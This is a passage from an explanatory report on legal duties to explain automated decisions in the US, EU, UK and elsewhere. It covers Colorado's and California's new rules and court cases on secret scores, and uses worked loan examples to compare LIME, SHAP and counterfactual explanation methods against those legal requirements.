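The withdrawal did not repeal the duty, because the circular had only interpreted existing law. ECOA still requires a statement of specific reasons, the commentary still requires the reasons to be accurate, and neither makes an exception for complicated models. The CFPB's April 2026 amendments to Regulation B concerned discrimination and left the notice requirements in place. Among other changes, they removed liability under the regulation for practices that look neutral but have discriminatory effects. A lender with an opaque model must therefore give the same reasons as in 2022, but it no longer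 has a clear warning from the regulator. An applicant who learns from a notice that a neutral-looking factor excludes a whole group now has less recourse under federal credit law.

Outside credit, no general federal law requires a private company to explain an automated decision to the person it affects. An employer that rejects someone because of a consumer report must give notices under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but these identify the report and its supplier and don't explain the employer's reasoning. Two states have written broader rules, both due to apply from 1 January 2027.

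### Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189

Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI systems in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The 2024 act would have made deployers state the principal reasons for an adverse decision. The governor signed its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the legislature dropped requirements including a duty of reasonable care, impact assessments, risk-management programmes and detailed disclosures to consumers.

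The new act covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It applies when the output of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) "materially influences" such a decision. This means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. A loan officer who gives real weight to the invented lender's score of −1.8 brings the decision under the act, even though the officer could have ignored the score. The trigger is therefore closer to that of Article 86 of the EU's AI Act than to that of the GDPR.

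When a covered decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to provide:

- a plain-language description of the decision and of the role the technology played in it
- a simple way to request more information, including the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of the personal data it used
- an explanation of the person's rights to correction and human review

This list does not include reasons. "We refused your application, and an automated score contributed to the decision" arguably describes both the decision and the system's role, but the applicant would not know why the score was low.

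In August 2026, the state attorney general's office published draft rules that would close that gap. The rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), would require the deployer to give the principal reasons specifically and accurately. If a score was one of those reasons, the deployer would also have to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. In one of the department's examples, a landlord charges a tenant a higher deposit because of a score of 82 out of 100 for the risk of property damage. The landlord would have to tell the tenant the score and that it came from their rental history and credit score. A deployer that could not accurately explain the principal reasons would be breaking the law. This requirement would extend the idea of the withdrawn federal circular from loans to jobs,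 housing and the act's other fields.

The department revised its draft on 6 October, so the August wording may not be final. A company might also argue that the attorney general may only "clarify" the disclosures, not add reasons to them. The department could reasonably reply that a notice without reasons would hardly meet the legislature's aim, stated in the act, of giving consumers "meaningful and understandable information about consequential decisions".

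The October draft has caused a separate dispute over how to tell whether a score influenced a human decision. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, sets out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. The draft presumes influence if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision agreed with it. Crenshaw objects that this treats correlation as causation, since a careful reviewer may reach the same result independently. That can happen, but the deployer can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. The applicant has no such records, so it seems fair to put the burden of proof on the deployer. The Chamber also wants deployers to disclose only categories of data sources, not each data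 broker's name, though names would be more useful to someone trying to trace an error. Consumer groups including EPIC, a privacy organisation, have asked for stronger rules.

After an adverse outcome, people can have factually wrong personal data corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. The refused applicant could correct a mistyped income but could not demand a different score for the same facts. People can also ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable", a limit that the act doesn't define. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, look at the available primary evidence, and not simply default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the principal factors behind that output, which is more explanation than the act expressly gives the affected person.

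The act has considerable exemptions. Most decisions by health-care organisations covered by the federal health privacy law are exempt from the main duties, but decisions about their own staff are not. Insurers subject to Colorado's existing insurance rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Fraud prevention and advertising are not consequential decisions under the act. A lender that already sends a federal adverse action notice need not send a second notice if the first also contains what Colorado requires. Deployers may withhold trade secrets if they tell the consumer they are doing so.

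Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties and consumer rights. The act gives individuals no new right to sue, though they can still sue under existing discrimination law. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless it was knowing or repeated. The law covers most important decisions about the state's residents, but the legislature gave the department only $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

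For now, the attorney general cannot enforce the 2024 act either. In April 2026 xAI, the company behind the Grok language model, sued to block the act on constitutional grounds. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, objecting to the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the court granted a pause on 27 April that the parties had agreed to. The attorney general may not start enforcement under the 2024 act, or under any replacement passed in the same session, for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts final rules to file that request, and had not filed it by mid-November.

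The state must adopt the rules by 1 January 2027, so the pause will probably continue after the act takes effect. Deployers will then have legal duties that nobody can enforce, and the order also protects them from later action over violations during the pause. xAI may need a new basis for its lawsuit, because the new act no longer contains the duty of care that it challenged. The order allows xAI to amend its complaint.

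### California's privacy rules

California has added rules on automated decisions to its general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that these rules apply only to businesses that have more than about $28 million in annual revenue, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn over half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information, while Colorado sets no such minimum.

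California's rules also have a narrower trigger. The technology must "substantially replace" human decision-making, meaning the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A clerk who simply approves every recommendation therefore doesn't count. If a loan officer meets these conditions when weighing a score, the rules don't entitle the applicant to an explanation, much as under the GDPR.

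Where the rules apply, they can give people more information than Colorado's statute. Before using the technology, the business must tell people what kinds of personal information affect its output and how the decision would be made without it. Afterwards, a person can ask how the system processed their information, including the parameters and the specific output, and how the business used that output. The business must also either let people opt out in favour of another process or let them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, with exceptions for some hiring and admissions tools.

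If the invented lender's refusals were fully automatic and the California rules covered its data, it would have to disclose the score of −1.8 and the parameters that produced it. The rules often would not cover the data, because the state's privacy act exempts personal information subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy. An ordinary consumer loan may therefore fall outside the rules, even though lending is on their list of significant decisions.

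### Secret scores and due process

When a public body uses a secret score, the affected person can also rely on the US Constitution's guarantee of due process, which requires the government to follow fair procedures before it takes away someone's liberty or property. Two courts have applied that guarantee to scoring systems whose makers kept the formula secret, and they reached opposite results.

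In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed Eric Loomis's prison sentence. Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a car used in a drive-by shooting, though he denied taking part in the shooting. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, commercial software that predicts reoffending, which rated him as high risk. The trial judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not check the scores' accuracy because the company behind COMPAS treated its method of weighing the factors as a trade secret.

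The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that the scores came from public records and Loomis's own answers to a questionnaire, so he could check those inputs, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It also ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that include the scores must carry a warning to judges that the formula is secret, that the scores are based on data about groups, and that some studies have raised questions about how the scores treat minority offenders.

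The court's point about inputs is weak. Someone can confirm every answer on a questionnaire and still be unable to find a mistake in how the software combines them. The written warning doesn't help much either, because a judge who has been warned to be careful still doesn't know how wrong a particular score is.

A federal trial court in Texas took that problem more seriously in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The school district rated its teachers with software that estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and it could dismiss those with low scores. The software company, SAS, kept its equations and code secret. The district did not check the scores itself, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them. Correcting one teacher's score could change the scores of others, so the district had a reason to delay corrections.

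The court found that teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct, and it let their claim of unfair procedure go to trial. It did not order SAS to reveal its formula. It said that a company may keep its formula secret, but that a public employer must stop using a secret formula for such decisions if it cannot offer fair procedures with it. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not independently verify.

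The rulings differ partly because the score mattered more in Houston. The Wisconsin court believed that Loomis would have received the same sentence anyway, whereas a Houston teacher could lose their job over a low score. *Loomis* is the stronger precedent because it is a final ruling by a state's highest court, while the Houston case never reached trial. But the Texas court's reasoning fits the purpose of due process better, since a right to contest a score is of little use to someone who cannot find out whether it is wrong. Both cases were about secrecy, and neither court had to decide what happens when the government discloses the whole model but nobody can understand it.

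### The United Kingdom, Brazil, South Korea and Quebec

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rule on automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Organisations may now take solely automated decisions in most circumstances, but tight restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. When a solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects, Article 22C requires the organisation to give the person information about it and to let them state their view, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

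Article 22C doesn't mention an explanation of the reasons. Under Article 15 of the UK law, people can still ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, as in the EU. However, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which interpreted those words as giving a right to an explanation, came after Brexit, so British courts may take it into account but do not have to follow it. Article 22D also lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement, so they can widen or narrow the group of people who have these rights.

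Under Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law, a person can ask for a review of a decision based solely on automated processing that affects their interests, including decisions about their credit profile. They can also request clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures. A company may refuse to disclose commercial secrets, but, unusually, the national data protection authority may then audit the system for discrimination, which gives a public body access to information the person can't see. Brazil removed the requirement for a human reviewer in 2019, so a company could arguably use software for the review too.

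Two South Korean laws cover explanations of AI decisions. Since March 2024, Article 37-2 of the *Personal Information Protection Act* has let people request an explanation of a fully automated decision and, in some cases, refuse one that significantly affects their rights or duties. The *AI Basic Act*, in force since January 2026, adds that people affected by an AI system's result should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind it, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. Because of that condition, a Korean company with a complex model could argue that no good explanation of it exists, which would not excuse the company in the EU.

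In Canada, Quebec's private-sector privacy law is one of the clearest on what a person should receive. Since September 2023, a business that makes a decision exclusively by automated processing must tell the person so no later than when it informs them of the decision. On request, it must disclose the personal information it used, the reasons, and the principal factors and parameters that led to the decision. The person can have the information corrected and can put their case to an employee who can review the decision. The law combines the American requirement to give principal reasons with the human contact that ECOA lacks, but it covers only decisions made without human involvement.

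The table compares these laws with the GDPR. The "on request" condition matters because a person who does not know that software made the decision is unlikely to ask.

| Law | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: ECOA and Regulation B | Refusal of credit or similar action, by a person or by software | Specific principal reasons, which must be accurate | Applicant, in the notice or on request | Lawsuit for damages, but no right to human review |
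| Colorado: SB 26-189, from January 2027 | Output that materially influences an important decision | The decision and the system's role, with principal reasons under the August draft rules | Affected person, within 30 days | Correction, and human review if commercially reasonable. Only the attorney general enforces |
| California: privacy rules, from January 2027 | Technology that substantially replaces human decision-making | How the system processed the data, its output and how the business used it | Affected person, on request, after a general notice in advance | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions |
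| EU: GDPR | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied, and the result | Affected person, on request | Human intervention and a right to contest |
| UK: Articles 22A to 22D | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Information about the decision, and about the logic under Article 15 | Affected person, with the logic on request | Human intervention and a right to contest |
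| Brazil: Article 20 | Solely automated decision that affects a person's interests | Criteria and procedures, except commercial secrets | Affected person, on request. The authority may audit if the company pleads secrecy | Review, not necessarily by a human |
| South Korea: Article 37-2 | Fully automated decision | An explanation of the decision | Affected person, on request | Refusal of the decision in some cases, or human reconsideration |
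| Quebec: private-sector privacy law | Decision based exclusively on automated processing | Data used, reasons, and principal factors and parameters | Affected person, on request, after notice that the decision was automated | Correction, and a chance to put their case to an employee who can review the decision |

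## How are explanations produced, and do they match what the law asks for?

A lender that uses a four-number formula can read the reasons for a refusal directly from the formula, but one that uses a large model needs a separate method to find them. Three widely used methods are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. All three can be model-agnostic, meaning that they work by feeding inputs to the model and recording its outputs, without looking inside it. The invented lender doesn't need these methods, but because its formula is known, we can easily check what each one shows and what it leaves out.

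### LIME

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) in 2016. The method builds a surrogate, a simple stand-in model that only has to be right for cases close to one applicant's. It takes four steps:

1. Create many variants of the applicant by changing the features at random.
2. Run each variant through the real model and record the score.
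3. Give each variant a weight, which is larger the more it resembles the applicant.
4. Fit a simple model to the scores, usually a weighted sum of a few features, so that errors on the closest variants count most.

In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the surrogate *g* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\bigl[f(z)-g(z)\bigr]^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi(z)=e^{-d(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

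Here *f(z)* is the real model's score for variant *z*, and *g(z)* is the surrogate's score. The weight *π(z)* shrinks as the distance *d* between the variant and the applicant *x* grows, and *σ* sets how quickly it shrinks. The last term, *Ω(g)*, keeps the surrogate simple by penalizing the use of many features.

LIME normally uses thousands of variants, but three are enough for the loan formula. The refused applicant scored −1.8. The score rises to −1.3 with an income of 3,500 euros instead of 3,000, to −1.4 with 4 years at the address instead of 2, and to −1.2 with one open loan instead of two. It therefore rises by 1.0 for each extra thousand euros and by 0.2 for each extra year, and falls by 0.6 for each extra loan. Leaving the penalty aside, LIME has recovered the lender's weights, because the formula is itself a weighted sum.

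With a less regular model, LIME's explanation depends on which inputs count as close to the applicant's. Suppose the lender ignored any income above 4,000 euros. If LIME tries incomes of 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 euros, it gives income a weight of 1.0. If it tries every thousand from 1,000 to 5,000 and counts them equally, the weight falls to 0.8, although the next thousand euros would still add 1.0 to this applicant's score.

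LIME also needs a score or a probability. If the software returned only "approve" or "refuse", it would refuse all three variants above, and the surrogate would give every feature a weight of zero.

A LIME weight measures how fast the score changes when a feature changes, not how much that feature hurt the applicant. Its size also depends on the feature's units. If the lender recorded income in euros rather than thousands of euros, the weight of income would drop from 1.0 to 0.001 and income would look like the least important feature. Software usually avoids this by rescaling the features before comparing them.

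### SHAP

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in 2017. It is a feature attribution method, which gives each feature a share of the responsibility for the output. In Górski's example, a rejected borrower learns that being 55 years old contributed 40% towards the rejection. The mathematics comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in the 1950s how to divide a team's winnings among members who contribute differently.

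SHAP explains the gap between the applicant's score and a baseline. Suppose the lender's average applicant earns 4,000 euros, has lived at the same address for 6 years and has 1 open loan, which gives a score of 0.6. SHAP starts with these values and swaps in the refused applicant's values one at a time. Changing the income to 3,000 euros lowers the score to −0.4, changing the time at the address to 2 years lowers it to −1.2, and adding the second loan lowers it to −1.8. Each factor's share of the gap is the change in score from its swap, which is −1.0 for income, −0.8 for time at the address and −0.6 for loans. The shares add up to the full gap of −2.4.

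Swapping in the loans first would give the same shares, because each feature in this formula works independently of the others. That isn't true of most models. Suppose the lender took off another 0.6 points from anyone who earns under 3,500 euros and also has more than one loan. Whichever of the two features came second would then get the blame for the whole deduction. SHAP avoids this by averaging over every possible order:

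$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\bigl[v(P_i^R\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^R)\bigr]$$

The share of feature *i* is *φᵢ*, and *n* is the number of features. *R* runs through all the orders in which one can swap in the features, and the set *P* contains the features that come before *i* in *R*. The score *v* uses the applicant's values for the features in *P* and the baseline values for the rest. With three features there are six orders. Income comes before loans in three of them and after loans in the other three, so each of the two gets half of the deduction. The shares become −1.3 for income, −0.9 for loans and −0.8 for the address, which add up to the new gap of −3.0.

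An exact calculation has to consider every combination of features, and 30 features have more than a billion combinations, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample or uses shortcuts that work only for certain kinds of model. For irregular models, the software also compares the applicant with many real applicants instead of one average person. Some of the mixtures it creates may be impossible, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

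The choice of baseline matters for the law. The official commentary on American credit rules describes two methods for finding the principal reasons for a decision. For a formula that adds up points, both are SHAP with different baselines. The invented lender's reasons are income, address and loans, in that order, if the baseline is the average of all applicants. Loans come before address if the baseline is applicants who only just passed. Neither order is more correct, because each comes from comparing the applicant with a different group.

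### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and colleagues proposed a method that skips the shares and looks for the smallest change that would have produced a different decision. Their search looks for an altered applicant *x′* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$\lambda\,\bigl[f(x')-y'\bigr]^2+d(x,x')$$

The target score is *y′*, which is 0 for the invented lender. The first term is a penalty for missing the target, and the program raises *λ* until the altered applicant's score is close enough to the target. The second term is the distance between the real applicant and the altered one. A common way to measure this distance is to divide the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies among applicants, then add up the results.

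For the refused applicant, several changes would bring the score to exactly 0:

- an income of 4,800 euros
- both loans repaid and an income of 3,600 euros
- 11 years at the same address

The nearest counterfactual depends on the measure of distance. Suppose income typically varies by 1,000 euros, the number of loans by 1 and the time at an address by 3 years. The distances are 1.8 for the higher income, 2.6 for the change in loans combined with a smaller rise in income, and 3.0 for the longer time at the address, so the lender would tell the applicant about the income. If time at an address typically varied by 6 years, its distance would fall to 1.5, and the nearest counterfactual would be nine more years at the address.

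That advice would be true but not very useful, because the basic formula doesn't account for which features a person can change or how hard the change would be. Górski describes a variant called actionable recourse, which suggests only steps that the person could take. A borrower can't become younger but might be able to cancel a credit card. Other programs, such as DiCE, return several different counterfactuals so that the person can choose.

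Counterfactuals have two advantages over LIME and SHAP. They take account of the threshold, which has no effect on the LIME weights or SHAP shares, and anyone with access to the model can check them by running the altered application. This check matters most when the model is irregular. If the lender ignored income above 4,000 euros, no salary could lift this applicant's score above −0.8 without a change in the loans or the address. The LIME weight of 1.0 would still suggest that another 1,800 euros a month would be enough, but one run of the model with that income would show that it isn't.

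### What each law can use

For a scoring model with a short table of features, SHAP comes closest to what American credit law requires, because it produces a ranked list of principal reasons even when the model has no points to add up. A counterfactual such as "We would have approved you at 4,800 euros" mentions only income, although the loans and the address also lowered the score. The lender has to combine LIME's weights with a comparison applicant's data before they show what counted against this applicant. SHAP also suits the draft Colorado rules best, because they too require principal reasons.

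Under the GDPR, the counterfactual is the better starting point, because the Court of Justice gave it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* as an example of an explanation that might be sufficient. But if the letter mentions only income, the applicant won't learn from it that the lender also looked at the address. A careful lender would therefore add a short list of the features and say whether each one counted for or against the applicant. A page of SHAP shares to two decimal places could fail because it is too complicated.

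The Consumer Credit Directive requires an explanation of the logic of the processing as well as its effects on the decision. SHAP shares and counterfactuals describe only the effects, so someone who knows the system has to explain the logic. The invented lender's system adds up three features and compares the total with a threshold.

None of the methods can explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure, which is the first thing Article 86 of the AI Act requires. SHAP gives the same three shares whether the loan officer relied entirely on the score of −1.8 or barely looked at it. The deployer has to get that information from its staff and records. The methods can only help explain the main elements of the decision, and only to the extent that the score was one of them.

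### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) compared ten methods more systematically in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. They started with 30 surveys of explainable AI, which together covered more than 100 methods, and focused on the methods that appeared in at least ten surveys.

A legal expert on the team read the AI Act's provisions on explanation, first literally and then in light of case law, regulators' statements and scholarship. The expert classified each duty by who receives the explanation, whether it concerns one output or the whole system, and whether it comes before or after a decision. The team translated the duties into three groups of properties. Faithfulness covers whether an explanation names only features that influenced the output, whether it names all of them, and whether it covers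 the model's full rationale. Robustness covers whether similar cases get similar explanations and whether someone could manipulate the result. Complexity covers how short and detailed the explanation is.

On this reading, an explanation under Article 86 must cover a single decision and be given after it. It must be short and stable, and name the features that mattered and no others. It should also be somewhat resistant to manipulation, but it does not have to be complete. This is close to the Court of Justice's position on the GDPR. Providers have different duties to deployers and regulators. The technical documentation under Article 11 must describe the whole system in detail before anyone uses it, so methods that explain only single decisions, including LIME and counterfactuals, do not qualify.

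The team rated every method from 1 to 5 on each property. To get the score for Article 86, they divided the ratings by five, gave manipulation half the weight of stability, and averaged the three groups. The table shows four of the methods. The figures for DiCE and LIME are calculated from the paper's ratings and formula. Anchors looks for a short rule that almost always leads to the same result. For the refused applicant, the rule might be "an income of 3,000 euros or less and at least two loans". Anyone who meets this rule is refused if they have lived at the same address for less than 11 years.

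| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Shortness | Overall for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE (counterfactual) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also scored highest for the duties to deployers (0.84) and for technical documentation (0.76). Its perfect score for faithfulness applies to exact calculations, and Sovrano and colleagues note that estimates can be less faithful. Counterfactuals lost most of their points on stability, because DiCE can return different suggestions each time it runs. For the affected person, the paper recommends using SHAP or a similar method as the basis and adding counterfactuals or simple rules to make the result easier to read.

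The ranking is useful for choosing between methods, but the numbers are less precise than they look. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers then changed all of them after reviewing the literature. They did not run the methods on a common set of decisions or show the explanations to applicants, judges or regulators. They say that the ratings are meaningful only relative to the other methods in the comparison, and that the scores do not prove compliance. Yet they also suggest reading a score as a percentage of regulatory alignment, which is misleading because the lowest rating is 1 out of 5, so a method with none of the required properties would still score 0.20.

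The ranking held when the researchers raised or lowered the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they didn't vary the ratings themselves or the equal weighting of faithfulness, robustness and complexity. If complexity, which favours short explanations, counted double, Anchors would score 0.76 and SHAP 0.75. That weighting is defensible because the Court of Justice emphasises concise explanations. So the claim that SHAP fits Article 86 best depends partly on a judgement about what affected people need, which the AI Act doesn't specify.

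### What lawyers make of the results

Other work that joins law and computer science has found larger gaps. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) looked beyond the AI Act to the duties of company directors, data protection, and product safety and liability. They concluded that each field of law needs explanations with different properties and that current methods don't fully provide them. The methods fall short mainly in correctness and in estimating how confident one can be in an explanation. The second shortcoming is easy to overlook because applicants normally see a SHAP share of −0.8 presented as a plain fact, even when the software estimated it from a small sample.

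Different requirements may lead to a different choice of method. Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé (2025), in *How should an explanation be?*, matched five technical requirements with five legal ones, and Sovrano and colleagues built on their approach. This matching has to be redone for each kind of system, and few small deployers employ people who can do it. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) describes a five-person team, including a former appeals court judge, that did it for a clinical decision support system, which is software that advises doctors.

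Few researchers have asked lawyers what they think of the explanations. *The explanation dialogues* did so with a questionnaire and follow-up interviews about a credit decision. The legal experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. This was a small qualitative study, so it can't show how common the problem is. Still, if data protection specialists struggle with an explanation, most borrowers will too, and the Court of Justice's standard depends on whether the borrower can understand it.

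Górski's call for a legal justification would apply even if the technical explanation were perfectly clear. He argues that a lender that sends a borrower only the output of methods like these may formally comply with the law without telling the borrower anything useful. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) likewise reports a broad consensus that the GDPR requires automated decisions to be justifiable.

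For consumer loans, one standard for such a justification is Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires a credit assessment to rest on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances". SHAP shows that the short time at the address lowered the applicant's score by 0.8 points compared with the average. Whether time at an address is an economic circumstance is a legal question that no calculation can answer, but the applicant would hardly think to ask it without the SHAP result. The methods are of more limited use in disputes over whether the model got a case right. According to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, LIME and counterfactuals can show only that the model errs somewhere near that case.

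### From a table to a CV

All of these results assume a list of features with known values. An employer that gives a language model a 600-word CV and asks whether to invite the candidate has no such list. LIME and SHAP can still run if they treat every word as a feature that is either present or deleted, but the explanations are much harder to use.

Suppose the model marks a candidate down for a two-year gap between jobs. The CV shows the gap only through two dates: one job ended in 2021 and the next began in 2023. Deleting either date hides the gap, so SHAP would split the effect between "2021" and "2023". The candidate would learn only that two numbers had counted against them. The employer could delete whole sentences instead of words, which gives more readable results, but how the text is divided then partly determines what the explanation can contain.

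Deleting words also produces texts that no applicant would send. The model's output for a CV with half its words missing may reflect the deletions more than how the model treats normal CVs. Choosing a baseline is equally difficult, because there is no average CV. If the employer uses a blank page, SHAP will explain why the candidate scored higher or lower than a blank page, which is not what people want to know.

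Counterfactuals have a similar problem with distance. The smallest edit that turns a rejection into an invitation might be to replace "helped run" with "ran", or to move a paragraph. Such an explanation could be true and still give the candidate no job-related reason for the rejection. A larger edit, such as adding a degree, makes more sense to a reader, but there are endless edits of that kind and no agreed way to measure which is closest to the original application.

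A language model can give different answers to the same CV, so the employer has to run each altered version several times to estimate how likely an invitation is. If it tests 1,000 versions 20 times each, it needs 20,000 runs to explain one rejection.

The nearest evidence on long documents comes from law. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) examined methods that pick out the passages behind a model's prediction of how the European Court of Human Rights would decide a case. The methods did well on automatic measures of faithfulness, but the passages differed substantially from those legal experts considered relevant. That doesn't prove the methods wrong, because the model may have relied on irrelevant passages. Someone who reads only the highlighted text can't tell whether the explanation is inaccurate or the model's decision was unsound.

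An employer could avoid part of the difficulty by having the language model extract facts from the CV, such as years of relevant experience, and using a simple formula to make the decision. SHAP and counterfactuals would then work as they do for the loan, and the candidate could check the extracted facts. But if the language model extracted two years of experience from a CV that listed five, neither method would explain the error.

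## Can an after-the-fact explanation be trusted, or must the model itself be readable?

Changing the comparison group changed the order of the invented lender's reasons. Income came first in each of those comparisons, but another reasonable group gives a different main reason, even though the formula shows exactly how the model works.

### The main reason depends on the comparison

SHAP takes the gap between an applicant's score and a baseline score and divides it among the features. Suppose the lender changes the baseline from the average applicant to applicants just above the cut-off who earn about as much as the refused applicant. On average, these applicants earn 3,200 euros, have lived at the same address for 8 years and have 1 open loan, which gives a score of 0.2.

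| Feature | Compared with the average applicant | Compared with similar earners just above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Years at address | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Open loans | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Total gap | −2.4 | −2.0 |

The main reason is now the address, although the model and the applicant are the same. Both columns are correct, but an applicant who reads "income" may look for better-paid work, while one who reads "length of residence" may decide there is nothing to do but wait. A refusal notice can list all three features here. If a model has a hundred features and the notice has room for only four reasons, the comparison group also affects which reasons are left out.

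Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found the same effect in a more realistic model they trained on simulated credit records. One applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of the available credit. Late payments were the main reason for the low score when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had only just passed. Heavy credit use became the main reason when the comparison was with people who had only just passed but had more similar payment histories, because they used only 27% of their available credit on average. *Do not explain without context* (2021) also reports that the importance of a variable in a credit model depends on whether a customer is compared with all customers, those who repaid or those who defaulted.

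In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a version of SHAP for writing refusal notices. It works with any reference point, and they discussed several without choosing one. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) that the legal setting narrows the choice. A notice has to explain why the lender refused an application rather than approving it, so they favour comparing the applicant with someone near the cut-off rather than with a very strong applicant. That makes sense, but it doesn't determine which reason comes first, since both of Sudjianto and Burakov's comparison groups had only just passed.

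SHAP can also hide a useful reason when it divides a joint effect between factors. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. SHAP assigns 2 points to each factor in the pair, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the pair would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the record of credit use was wrong, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

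### When methods disagree

The choice of method can matter as much as the choice of baseline. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. The researchers developed six measures of agreement from the interviews. The table shows these measures for the two explanations of the loan refusal, with the two largest contributions counted as the top features.

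| Measure | What it counts | Result for the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that appear in both explanations | 0.5 |
| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both and push the score the same way | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and direction | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the full rankings, from −1 to 1 | −0.5 |
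| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that have the same order in both | 0.33 |

Krishna and colleagues ran six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, on models for tables, news text and photographs. The methods disagreed more on a German credit dataset with 20 features than on a seven-feature dataset on criminal defendants. For news text, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the most important words. For photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when each feature was a whole region of the picture, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but some other methods hardly agreed on individual pixels.

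Some of this disagreement is harmless. LIME ranks the loan features by their weights and puts open loans ahead of the address, while SHAP, with the average applicant as the baseline, reverses that order. Neither is wrong, because LIME's weights and SHAP's shares measure different things. The disagreement becomes a problem when a lender has to choose one ranking for a letter.

There is little sign that practitioners have a sound way to choose between conflicting explanations. In a separate survey by Krishna and colleagues, 25 researchers and industry practitioners compared pairs of them. In 32% of cases, participants preferred one because it better matched their intuition, which tests whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful. Fourteen participants said they met such conflicts in their own work, and twelve of them either relied on a personal rule of thumb or had no answer.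 The study's headline figure of 86% therefore rests on only 14 people.

Testing explanations for faithfulness may not settle which one to trust, because the tests can give conflicting results. Shanklin and colleagues show this for tests that include sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency measures whether the model would reach the same result from the named features alone, and comprehensiveness measures whether removing them would weaken the result. Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant who has two unpaid debts, either of which would be enough for a refusal. An explanation that names only one debt does well on sufficiency, because that debt alone leads to a refusal, but badly on comprehensiveness, because the model would still refuse the applicant without it.

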